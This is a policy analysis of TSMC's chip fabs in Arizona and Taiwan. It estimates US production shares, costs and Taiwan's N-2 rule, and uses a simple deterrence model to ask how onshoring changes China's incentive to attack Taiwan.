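Arizona would make 13% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2028 and 18% in 2030 if its second fab is full by the end of 2028 and its third and fourth by the end of 2030. This estimate assumes that TSMC's advanced production in Taiwan starts at 275,000 wafers a month, the middle of Jones's range, and grows by 10% a year. It also assumes that each new Arizona fab adds 20,000 wafers a month, which Tom's Hardware gives as the size of a typical 2 nm production unit.

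The other rows of the table require more guesswork. For 2 nm and newer processes, they assume that:

- these make up 40% of TSMC's advanced wafers in Taiwan in 2028 and 60% in 2030
- Intel makes 30,000 such wafers a month in the United States
- Samsung makes 10,000 in Texas in 2028 and 20,000 in 2030, plus 20,000 in South Korea.

The projection for AI accelerators uses Nvidia's estimated need of 23,000 wafers a month in 2026 as demand for the whole market. It assumes that this demand grows by 50% a year and that half the output of TSMC's second, third and fourth Arizona fabs goes to accelerators.

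| Wafers a month | US share, end of 2028 | US share, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 4 nm and newer | 50,000 of 383,000 (13%) | 90,000 of 493,000 (18%) |
| All companies, 2 nm and newer | 40,000 of 193,000 (21%) | 90,000 of 352,000 (26%) |
| AI accelerators | 10,000 of 52,000 (19%) | 30,000 of 116,000 (26%) |

Intel and Samsung account for all of the American 2 nm wafers in 2028, so the 21% figure is a poor guide to where Nvidia could get its chips. The American share of finished accelerators would also be lower than the share of wafers, and could be close to zero in 2028 if the packaging plants are late. If American plants could package half of the country's accelerator wafers in 2030, about 13% of the world's accelerators would come from the United States, most of them with Korean memory.

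These results depend heavily on how fast Taiwan's output grows. If it did not grow, Arizona would account for 25% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2030. If it grew as assumed but the fourth Arizona fab was late, Arizona's share would be 15%. Taiwan's economics ministry also expects 15%, though for processes below 5 nm.

Other forecasts of the US share are higher, partly because they count more companies and older processes. TrendForce has predicted that the United States will have over 20% of advanced capacity by 2030, and the 2024 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the American industry's trade body predicted 28% of capacity below 10 nm by 2032. TSMC said in 2025, without giving a date, that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and newer would be in Arizona once it had finished the six fabs then planned. On the assumptions above, that share would be only 14% in 2030, so the fifth and sixth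 fabs would have to supply much of the difference.

### What stays in Taiwan

TSMC develops each new process in Taiwan and starts volume production there, close to the engineers who designed it. Its Arizona fabs get the process years later. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in December 2022, nearly five years before its second Arizona fab will. It began making 2 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2025, and if the third Arizona fab opens in late 2028, the gap will shrink to about three years.

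The planned research centre in Arizona will not change this quickly. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity for it and reach high volume. A14 is due to enter volume production in 2028, and two improved versions in 2029, so most of the work on A14 has already been done in Taiwan. Even if TSMC moved much of its research to Arizona in 2027, the first process developed there would probably not reach high volume until the early 2030s.

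TSMC is also building in Taiwan. Wei said in July 2026 that it had 13 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants under construction or planned there over the next several years, which is more than it plans to have in Arizona. According to StatementDog's summary of TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a significant share of future 2 nm capacity will be in the United States, but Taiwan will remain the main base.

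Suppliers are moving more slowly than the fabs. Wei has said that Arizona will become an "independent" cluster able to make at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. On the assumptions above, Arizona would be just short of that capacity in 2030. Independence would also require local chemicals, spare parts and photomasks. The Texas application includes a photomask workshop, according to Downing (2026) in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. This suggests that TSMC wants to bring more of this production to America over time.

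### From subsidies to tariffs

The US government began by paying companies to build chip factories in the United States. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for the factories and a tax credit worth 25% of what companies invested in them. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend. Intel, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix also received awards.

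Trump preferred tariffs to grants, but his administration kept parts of the programme. In 2025 it converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares, giving the government about 10% of the company. The same year, Congress raised the tax credit to 35% for projects that began construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab four weeks before that deadline, and the deadline may have influenced the timing.

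In late September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had proposed to Taiwan that each side make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led its trade negotiators, answered within days that the two sides had not discussed such a split and that Taiwan would not agree to one.

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement in January 2026. The United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI-related industries. NIST calls a second $250 billion in the agreement "additional Taiwan investment", but the Stimson Center describes it as credit that Taiwan's government will provide to those companies. If so, adding the two sums to get $500 billion of new factories could count some money twice, because a company could borrow from the second to pay for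 its part of the first. TSMC's spending counts toward the first sum, according to *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026).

The agreement also rewards companies for building in America by exempting some of their imports from chip tariffs. While a company is building a fab, it can import 2.5 times the fab's planned output duty-free. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times, so a company that wants to keep a large allowance has a reason to start another.

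### What the 40% refers to

Lutnick has used 40% for two different goals. In September 2025 he said he wanted the United States to make 40%, and perhaps half, of the chips it needs by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. In January 2026 he said the objective was to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to America. Cheng was responding to the second goal when she said in February 2026 that moving 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity was impossible. The Stimson Center describes the first goal but cites a Reuters article about Cheng's response to the second. Neither government listed a 40% target among the agreement's terms.

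The difference is large. Jones estimates that TSMC now makes about 305,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan and Arizona combined. American customers bring in about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. The table assumes that they also order about three-quarters of its advanced wafers, and that new capacity costs $25–35 billion for every 20,000 wafers a month, the figure Tom's Hardware gives for 2 nm production.

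| Meaning of 40% | Arizona's output needed (wafers a month) | Cost of the extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of American customers' orders | 92,000 | $77–108 billion |
| 40% of TSMC's output, with Taiwan's falling to match | 122,000 | $115–161 billion |
| 40% of TSMC's output, with Taiwan's unchanged | 183,000 | $192–268 billion |

TSMC's Arizona factories might make 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2028, so TSMC would miss all three targets during Trump's term, and Cheng's answer is right about the timetable. The first target looks achievable later, because Arizona could reach about 90,000 wafers in 2030, though American orders will have grown by then. The pledged $265 billion might eventually pay for enough capacity to meet the third target at today's level of demand. But Lutnick's January goal also included the suppliers, which would be harder to move than TSMC.

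### Taiwan's rules on its newest technology

Taiwan's government has a policy of keeping TSMC's newest process in Taiwan. It has described the rule as "N-1" or, since late 2025, "N-2", where N is the newest generation in Taiwan and the number is how many generations behind a foreign fab must be. After TSMC's July 2026 pledge, the Cabinet repeated that it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

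Whether TSMC's plans satisfy N-2 depends on what counts as a generation. Suppose 2 nm production begins in Arizona in 2029, when A14 is the newest process in Taiwan. If A16 counts as a separate generation, 2 nm is two generations behind and the fab complies. But Wei describes A14 as a full step from 2 nm, which would put Arizona only one generation behind. If the third fab also made A16 chips that year, it would break N-2 under either count. Officials could avoid a dispute by counting A16 as a generation, delaying approval or returning to N-1.

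Their main means of enforcement is the approval that companies must get from the economics ministry before making large investments abroad. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act to let the ministry refuse approval or attach conditions on grounds of national security or economic harm. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined at most NT$10 million (about $310,000), which TSMC earned in less than two minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The government has more influence as TSMC's largest shareholder, with about 6% of the company and a seat on its board. TSMC also needs the government's help with land, water and electricity for its new fabs in Taiwan.

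Taiwan's National Security Act makes it a crime to take protected technologies, including advanced chip processes, out of the country without permission. In August 2025 prosecutors used it to charge three current and former TSMC engineers over the theft of secrets about the company's 2 nm process. One had gone to work for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines, so Taiwan was willing to use the law even when the suspected beneficiary was from a friendly country.

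These powers protect Taiwan's lead from companies and individuals, but they protect it less well from pressure from Washington, because the officials who decide on TSMC's applications work for the same Taiwanese government that negotiates with Washington over tariffs and arms.

### Cost and construction time

TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points in the first years and three to four later. The company can afford this, since its margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. But the extra cost per chip may be high. If foreign fabs brought in a tenth of revenue and lowered the overall margin by three points, their production costs would be about 59 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 29 cents in Taiwan. If they brought in a fifth and lowered the margin by the same amount, their costs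 would be 44 cents. Part of the gap arises because a new fab has to cover the cost of its machines before it runs at full capacity.

Early results from TSMC's first Arizona fab were uneven. The company's American subsidiary earned NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 but only NT$41 million in the third, as TSMC prepared the second fab, according to Taiwan News. Chen reports that the first fab was contributing to profits again by July 2026.

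The Texas application helps show where the extra cost comes from. About $14 billion of the $22.6 billion investment is for machinery, which costs roughly the same anywhere, and $8.6 billion is for buildings and land. If building cost twice as much in Texas as in Taiwan, the same fab would cost $4.3 billion, or 19%, less in Taiwan. The fab's 2,099 workers would earn an average of $133,000, or $279 million a year. Spread over ten years, the investment comes to $2.26 billion a year, eight times the wage bill. American wages are therefore a smaller obstacle than construction costs, although construction costs also include wages.

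Building also takes longer. TSMC expects to start construction in Texas in 2027 and production in 2031. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that the company plans to open a new 3 nm fab in that Taiwanese city in the first half of 2028. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because TSMC already has large fabs in Tainan and may have begun preparing the site earlier. But Wei said in 2025 that construction in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because every step needed a permit. Local officials had no rules for parts of such a complex factory, so TSMC spent $35 million helping to draw up 18,000 of them. Later fabs in Phoenix should benefit from that work, but TSMC may have to repeat some of it in another state.

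Water is scarce in Phoenix. At 2,200 gallons a wafer, a campus making 100,000 wafers a month would use 220 million gallons a month. TSMC expects to finish a recycling plant in 2028 that can reuse at least 90% of the water, which would cut fresh water use to about 22 million gallons a month.

Finding enough skilled workers may be harder. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it lacked people who could install the machines, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan, which annoyed local unions. TSMC says the first three fabs will need 6,000 employees, and Wei expects the whole campus to create 18,000 jobs at the company. TSMC will have to train many of these workers while it staffs 13 new plants in Taiwan, and visa rules limit how many experienced engineers it can send to Arizona.

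## How new factories would change deterrence

Whether new fabs in the United States make war more likely depends mainly on how American dependence on Taiwan affects Washington's willingness to fight. Fabs in Arizona weaken deterrence if the need for chips would draw the United States into a war, but strengthen it if the fear of losing chips would keep the country out. Chinese fabs weaken deterrence more straightforwardly, because they reduce what China would lose in a war.

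### Three effects on China's decision

Under the decision rule, China attacks when V + K − L − qW > S, and the base example comes to −10. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American fabs reduce the US stake in Taiwan (q falls from 0.5 to 0.35) | 100 − 60 − 35 = +5 | Attack |
| American fabs free Washington from the fear of losing its supply (q rises to 0.6) | 100 − 60 − 60 = −20 | No attack |
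| Chinese fabs replace part of Taiwan's supply (L falls from 60 to 45) | 100 − 45 − 50 = +5 | Attack |

These effects can add up or offset each other. If China needs Taiwan less but American commitment grows, the left side is 100 − 45 − 60 = −5, and China still holds back. If China needs Taiwan less and American commitment also weakens, the left side is 100 − 45 − 35 = +20.

TSMC could itself help China catch up. *Star Hostage* (Brazil and Brazil, 2026) reports that staff have moved between TSMC's operations in China and several sanctioned Chinese firms. It warns that if TSMC lost its dominance, the silicon shield would be much weaker and American support for Taiwan might suffer too. In that case, both L and q would fall.

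### Whether dependence brings America in or keeps it out

A U.S. president deciding whether to fight for Taiwan would compare the likely results of fighting and staying out. The need for chips directly affects that comparison only if fighting would change whether the United States gets them, which depends on what China does.

| China's move | Chip supply if America stays out | Chip supply if America fights | Effect of American fabs on willingness to fight |
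|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects ships but lets chips through | Continues | Probably stops | Increase |
| Blockades the island until the fabs stop | Stops | Might resume if the blockade breaks | Decrease |
| Invades and wrecks the fabs | Stops | Stops | Little direct effect |

The case for building chip factories in the United States is strongest when China inspects ships but lets chips through. If the United States relied on Taiwan, firing first would put its own chip supply at risk, and Beijing could use that risk to keep it out of the conflict. With enough factories at home, the United States could act more freely. A secure supply might also help it keep up a long war after an invasion, as Martin and colleagues argued.

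A blockade is the strongest case for the view that new factories would weaken deterrence. Breaking a blockade might save the chip supply, so a country that needed the chips would have one more reason to try. American fabs would weaken that reason for the United States, which could make a full blockade less risky for China, even if they also made inspections riskier.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that making more chips in the US would be good for Taiwan's safety. In September 2025 he said he had told Taiwan that "it's vital for you to have us produce 50%", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025). He also spoke of "some kind of security guarantee" in return, according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025).

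A firm guarantee would raise q whatever happened to the chip trade. But in return for factories that will stand in America for decades, Taiwan would get a promise that a later president could quickly withdraw. Four months after the January 2026 trade agreement, President Trump was treating arms sales to Taiwan as leverage with China.

Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran against Trump for the Republican nomination, promised to defend Taiwan only until the United States could make the chips itself, according to Fortune (2024). In 2024, Trump complained that Taiwan "took all of our chip business" and asked why America was protecting it. Chip plants in the United States would remove Ramaswamy's reason for defending Taiwan, but might also ease Trump's resentment. The survey by Lin and colleagues found Americans more willing to defend a country that had built such plants in the United States, so the plants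 may strengthen rather than weaken voters' support for defending Taiwan.

### Spreading production among allies

Pham and Scholten support building a TSMC fab in Arizona but oppose copying the whole supply chain inside the United States. The fab gives the United States some insurance, while the machines, chemicals and design software still come from several allied countries. They think the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough chips to get through a war over the island.

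They also want export controls on China to be narrow, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. Broad controls push China to replace its foreign suppliers, which lowers L.

Mayer and colleagues offer the closest numerical estimate, although their model covers trade between the United States and China, not Taiwan's chips. If American tariffs made it 25% more expensive to sell Chinese goods in the United States, the chance of settling a dispute peacefully would fall by about three percentage points. Both countries would lose less from a war because they would already be trading less with each other.

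The effect is small because trade accounts for only about 1.3 percentage points of the 14.4% of consumption that Americans would lose in a war. Most of the rest comes from damage to productivity. Mayer and colleagues find that cutting trade can still benefit American security if the chance of a peaceful settlement is already 70% or less, because war is then likely enough that reducing its damage matters more than preventing it.

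Their result supports Pham and Scholten's general warning, but not the distinction they draw between an Arizona fab and a fully American supply chain. Spreading production among allies keeps K, the value of captured fabs, close to zero, but the intervention argument depends on America needing Taiwan specifically. An Arizona fab that uses Dutch machines leaves the United States dependent on the Netherlands, which China is not threatening to invade. If such fabs met most American needs, the US stake in Taiwan would fall almost as far as if every input were American. Pham and Scholten's advice therefore works best while the allied fabs are too small to replace Taiwan's.

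### Whether Taiwan can keep the core at home

Taiwanese officials say new plants in the United States will not weaken the shield, because the core of the industry is staying in Taiwan. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun told Washington that Taiwan's network of chip companies, built over decades, could not be relocated and would keep growing at home (Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026)). In July 2026, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin said that however many fabs the United States built, "it won't be that many" compared with the 16 he said TSMC was planning in Taiwan (ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026)).

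Demand for AI chips makes this position more plausible, since TSMC can expand in both countries at once. But the two governments describe the plan differently. In September 2026 Lutnick said Taiwan had agreed to bring 40% of its chip production to America. According to Chen and Chi in *Lutnick*, Kung said the same week that Taiwan remained the main production base and that American capacity would grow alongside it.

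Taiwan's policy of allowing only older processes abroad also has no clear legal basis. Science minister Wu Cheng-wen told the legislature in December 2026 that the government was following the "N-2" rule but had never written it down, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai called it a tacit understanding between government and industry. Liu Shu-pin, an opposition legislator, objected that without a law or penalties, companies might leave if Taiwan became unstable. In a crisis with China, when the shield would matter most, TSMC's customers would also press hardest for production elsewhere.

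Finding enough engineers may be harder than keeping the newest process. Wu said too few people in Taiwan complete master's degrees or doctorates related to semiconductors, about 5,000 a year. Liu said the annual number of science and engineering graduates had fallen by 32% in about two decades.

Taiwanese officials are probably right that Taiwan will keep most of the world's chip production, but the United States could still become much less dependent on it. Arizona's projected 90,000 wafers a month in 2030 would be a small part of TSMC's advanced output, but 78% of the wafers that the world's AI accelerators might need that year. That percentage is slightly higher than America's recent share of new AI computing power. In an emergency, the US government could reserve Arizona's output for AI and supply most American data centres, provided that the production lines could make the required designs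 and American plants could package the chips. Phone makers and other customers would then face shortages.

### Goldstein's warning

Lyle Goldstein opposes going to war over Taiwan's chips, and worries that TSMC's investment in American plants will make America too willing to fight. He accepts that the plants should in theory reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. But he thinks the investment could give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American help.

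TSMC's Arizona fabs rely on Taiwan for new processes, experienced engineers and, for now, advanced packaging, so a war would also hurt American factories and workers. Arizona politicians would have a stake in TSMC that they did not have before 2020.

Goldstein and Lutnick both expect the investment to raise q. They disagree about whether this is good for the United States. A higher q helps to deter China but makes American involvement more likely if deterrence fails. Suppose there is a 6% chance that China attacks in the next decade, and a 50% chance that America then fights. The chance of a war between them is

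0.06 × 0.5 = 3%

If q rises to 0.6, that chance falls only if the chance of an attack drops by more than a sixth, to below 5%.

The stronger commitment would deter Chinese leaders only if they noticed it. They can read a treaty, but they can only guess how much a factory in Phoenix would influence an American president. Goldstein's concern is therefore most persuasive if the investment gradually ties America to Taiwan without convincing Beijing that America would fight. Beijing could then misjudge America's intentions, as Saddam Hussein apparently did before invading Kuwait.

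### Whether China would gain by acting early

Some people fear that China will attack before the new fabs open, while others fear it will wait until America no longer needs Taiwan. Both predictions could be reasonable, but they rest on different assumptions about q and how much China already wants to attack.

Suppose the fabs change q to 0.35 or 0.6 by 2031 and nothing else changes. The table gives the value of an attack now and in 2031, first if control of Taiwan is worth 100 to China's leaders, as in the base example, and then if it is worth 115.

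| Value of control | Effect of American fabs on q | Attack now | Attack in 2031 | China's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Falls to 0.35 | −10 | +5 | Wait, then attack |
| 100 | Rises to 0.6 | −10 | −20 | Never attack |
| 115 | Falls to 0.35 | +5 | +20 | Wait, then attack |
| 115 | Rises to 0.6 | +5 | −5 | Attack now |

China has a reason to hurry only if it already considers an attack worthwhile and expects American commitment to grow. If dependence on Taiwan would bring the United States into a war, China does better by waiting for that dependence to fall. If the intervention argument is right, the 2030s are therefore more worrying than the next few years.

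The contest over AI could still give China a reason to act early, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn. China would gain by destroying chip production, so it could have this reason even if q, the chance of American intervention, were about to fall.

China's progress in chipmaking is a reason to wait, because an attack would hurt it less once its own fabs could replace Taiwan's. But Xi Jinping may be less patient than assumed in the table. He has tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist rule in his lifetime, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If he valued a gain in 2031 at less than a quarter of the same gain today, he would prefer an attack now, at +5, to one in 2031, at +20.

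American announcements could also affect China's timing. Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in January 2029. TSMC's construction schedule makes that very unlikely. But if Beijing believed him, it might wait until it thought Washington would care less about Taiwan.

Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their own advice depends on timing. They assume that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. Suppose strict export controls and full onshoring cut the yearly risk by a quarter for five years, by preserving America's technological lead, and then raised it by half for the next 15 years as both countries became more self-sufficient. The result depends on when the danger is greatest:

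| Yearly risk without the policy | Chance of war in 20 years without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 33% | 41% |
| 5% for five years, then 0.5% | 28% | 26% |

Rapid onshoring does harm if the risk is steady over time, but helps slightly if most of the risk comes early. Someone who expects a crisis before 2031 can therefore accept Pham and Scholten's reasoning and still favour the policy.

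### Three outcomes for about 2030

Military deterrence would have to do more if chips did less. The decision rule has so far assumed that an invasion succeeds. If China expects to succeed with probability r, control of Taiwan is worth only r × V to it, and with K and S at zero it holds back as long as

r ≤ (L + qW) / V

The table gives the highest chance of success at which China would still hold back. A lower percentage means Taiwan and its partners need stronger defences.

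| Outcome | L | q | If control is worth 100 | If control is worth 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan still dominant | 60 | 0.5 | Any chance | 73% |
| Substantial US share, weaker commitment | 60 | 0.35 | 95% | 63% |
| Substantial US share, stronger commitment | 60 | 0.6 | Any chance | 80% |
| Both powers largely self-sufficient | 40 | 0.35 | 75% | 50% |

Current plans suggest that Taiwan will remain dominant in 2030. China would still need its ordinary chips, and the United States would still need its packaging and newest processes, so both mechanisms would deter an attack about as well as they do now. An attack would also do more damage to American AI in this outcome than in any other. If China valued control of Taiwan at 150, chips alone would not deter it, and it would also have to expect at least a 27% chance of failure.

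If the United States made a large enough share of advanced chips to cover most of its AI needs, China would still fear harming itself in a war over Taiwan, because Arizona's fabs would not supply Chinese factories cut off from the island. The prospect of American intervention could deter China less or more, depending on whether dependence on Taiwan had been drawing Washington in or holding it back. American forces could make up for a weaker economic interest if Beijing believed that Washington would use them for other reasons, such as protecting Japan. The United States is more likely to reach this level of production in the 2030s than by 2030, because the Arizona packaging plants and later fabs will take years to reach full output.

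Neither mechanism would have much effect if both countries were largely self-sufficient. In the last row, chips no longer add the example's 20 points to L or 0.15 to q. Military deterrence and the other costs of war would have to prevent an attack on their own, but China would have fewer reasons to attack over chips, since it would not need Taiwan's fabs and destroying them would barely slow American AI. China's political claim to Taiwan would remain. China is very unlikely to reach this point by 2030 without its own EUV machines, although the rule would give similar results if its leaders wrongly believed it had.

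### Taiwan's other sources of protection

Taiwan is trying to make itself valuable in other ways and harder to conquer. In *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, Campbell (2026) describes Taiwan's bet on chips, AI servers and drones, and the political and commercial obstacles it faces.

AI servers are already a large part of Taiwan's exports. According to Chatterjee's *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (2026), exports rose 44.2% to $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up a third of them, about $192 billion. This trade gives American technology companies another reason to care about the island, but server assembly is far easier to move abroad than chipmaking. If the government spends the tax revenue on defence, that revenue may protect Taiwan more than the trade itself.

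Drones are a much smaller business but could help more directly in a war. Taiwan wants to supply countries that are avoiding Chinese parts (Liao, 2026, *Taiwan advances efforts to become global drone hub with non-China supply chain*). Drone exports had passed $148 million by June 2026 (Yip, 2026, *‘Trusted and resilient’*). That is less than a thousandth of the value of the data-processing machines, so the drone trade alone will not give other countries much reason to defend Taiwan.

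Exports let manufacturers build at a scale the home market can't support, and Taiwan could use the same factories to supply its own forces. Cheap drones could attack landing ships and make an invasion more likely to fail. In the base example, chips provide 35 points of deterrence. If they provided none, Taiwan could make up the difference by lowering China's expected chance of success from 100% to 65%. Taiwan's drone makers are still far from offering that protection because their costs are high and they have no battlefield experience.

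David Feith, the former White House official, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that too little investment in asymmetric defence would be a concern, Fan reports. Asymmetric defence means using relatively cheap weapons, such as mines, drones and mobile missiles, against a stronger opponent. If trust in the silicon shield has held down Taiwan's military spending, as Defense Priorities suspects, onshoring could help by removing some of that trust, which might persuade voters to pay for more weapons.

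Taiwan is also seeking closer economic ties with America's partners. In January 2026 it joined the United States in a statement supporting the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement to secure the AI supply chain. By April the declaration had 14 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan. The Stimson Center thinks this cooperation could strengthen the shield by giving Washington a larger interest in the island, but says Washington must first repair the trust it lost by pressing Taiwan to move production.

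Membership would not oblige anyone to fight for Taiwan, since the declaration concerns supply chains, but it might help the members agree on sanctions or keep materials flowing in a crisis. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues for combining economic resilience with military readiness and careful diplomacy to deter quieter forms of pressure as well as an invasion (Hoover Institution's *Eyck Freymann On Why Taiwan Matters* (2026)). Stocks of fuel and food would help Taiwan withstand a blockade no matter how many chips were made in Arizona, and Taiwan can build up those stocks much faster than the United States can build fabs.
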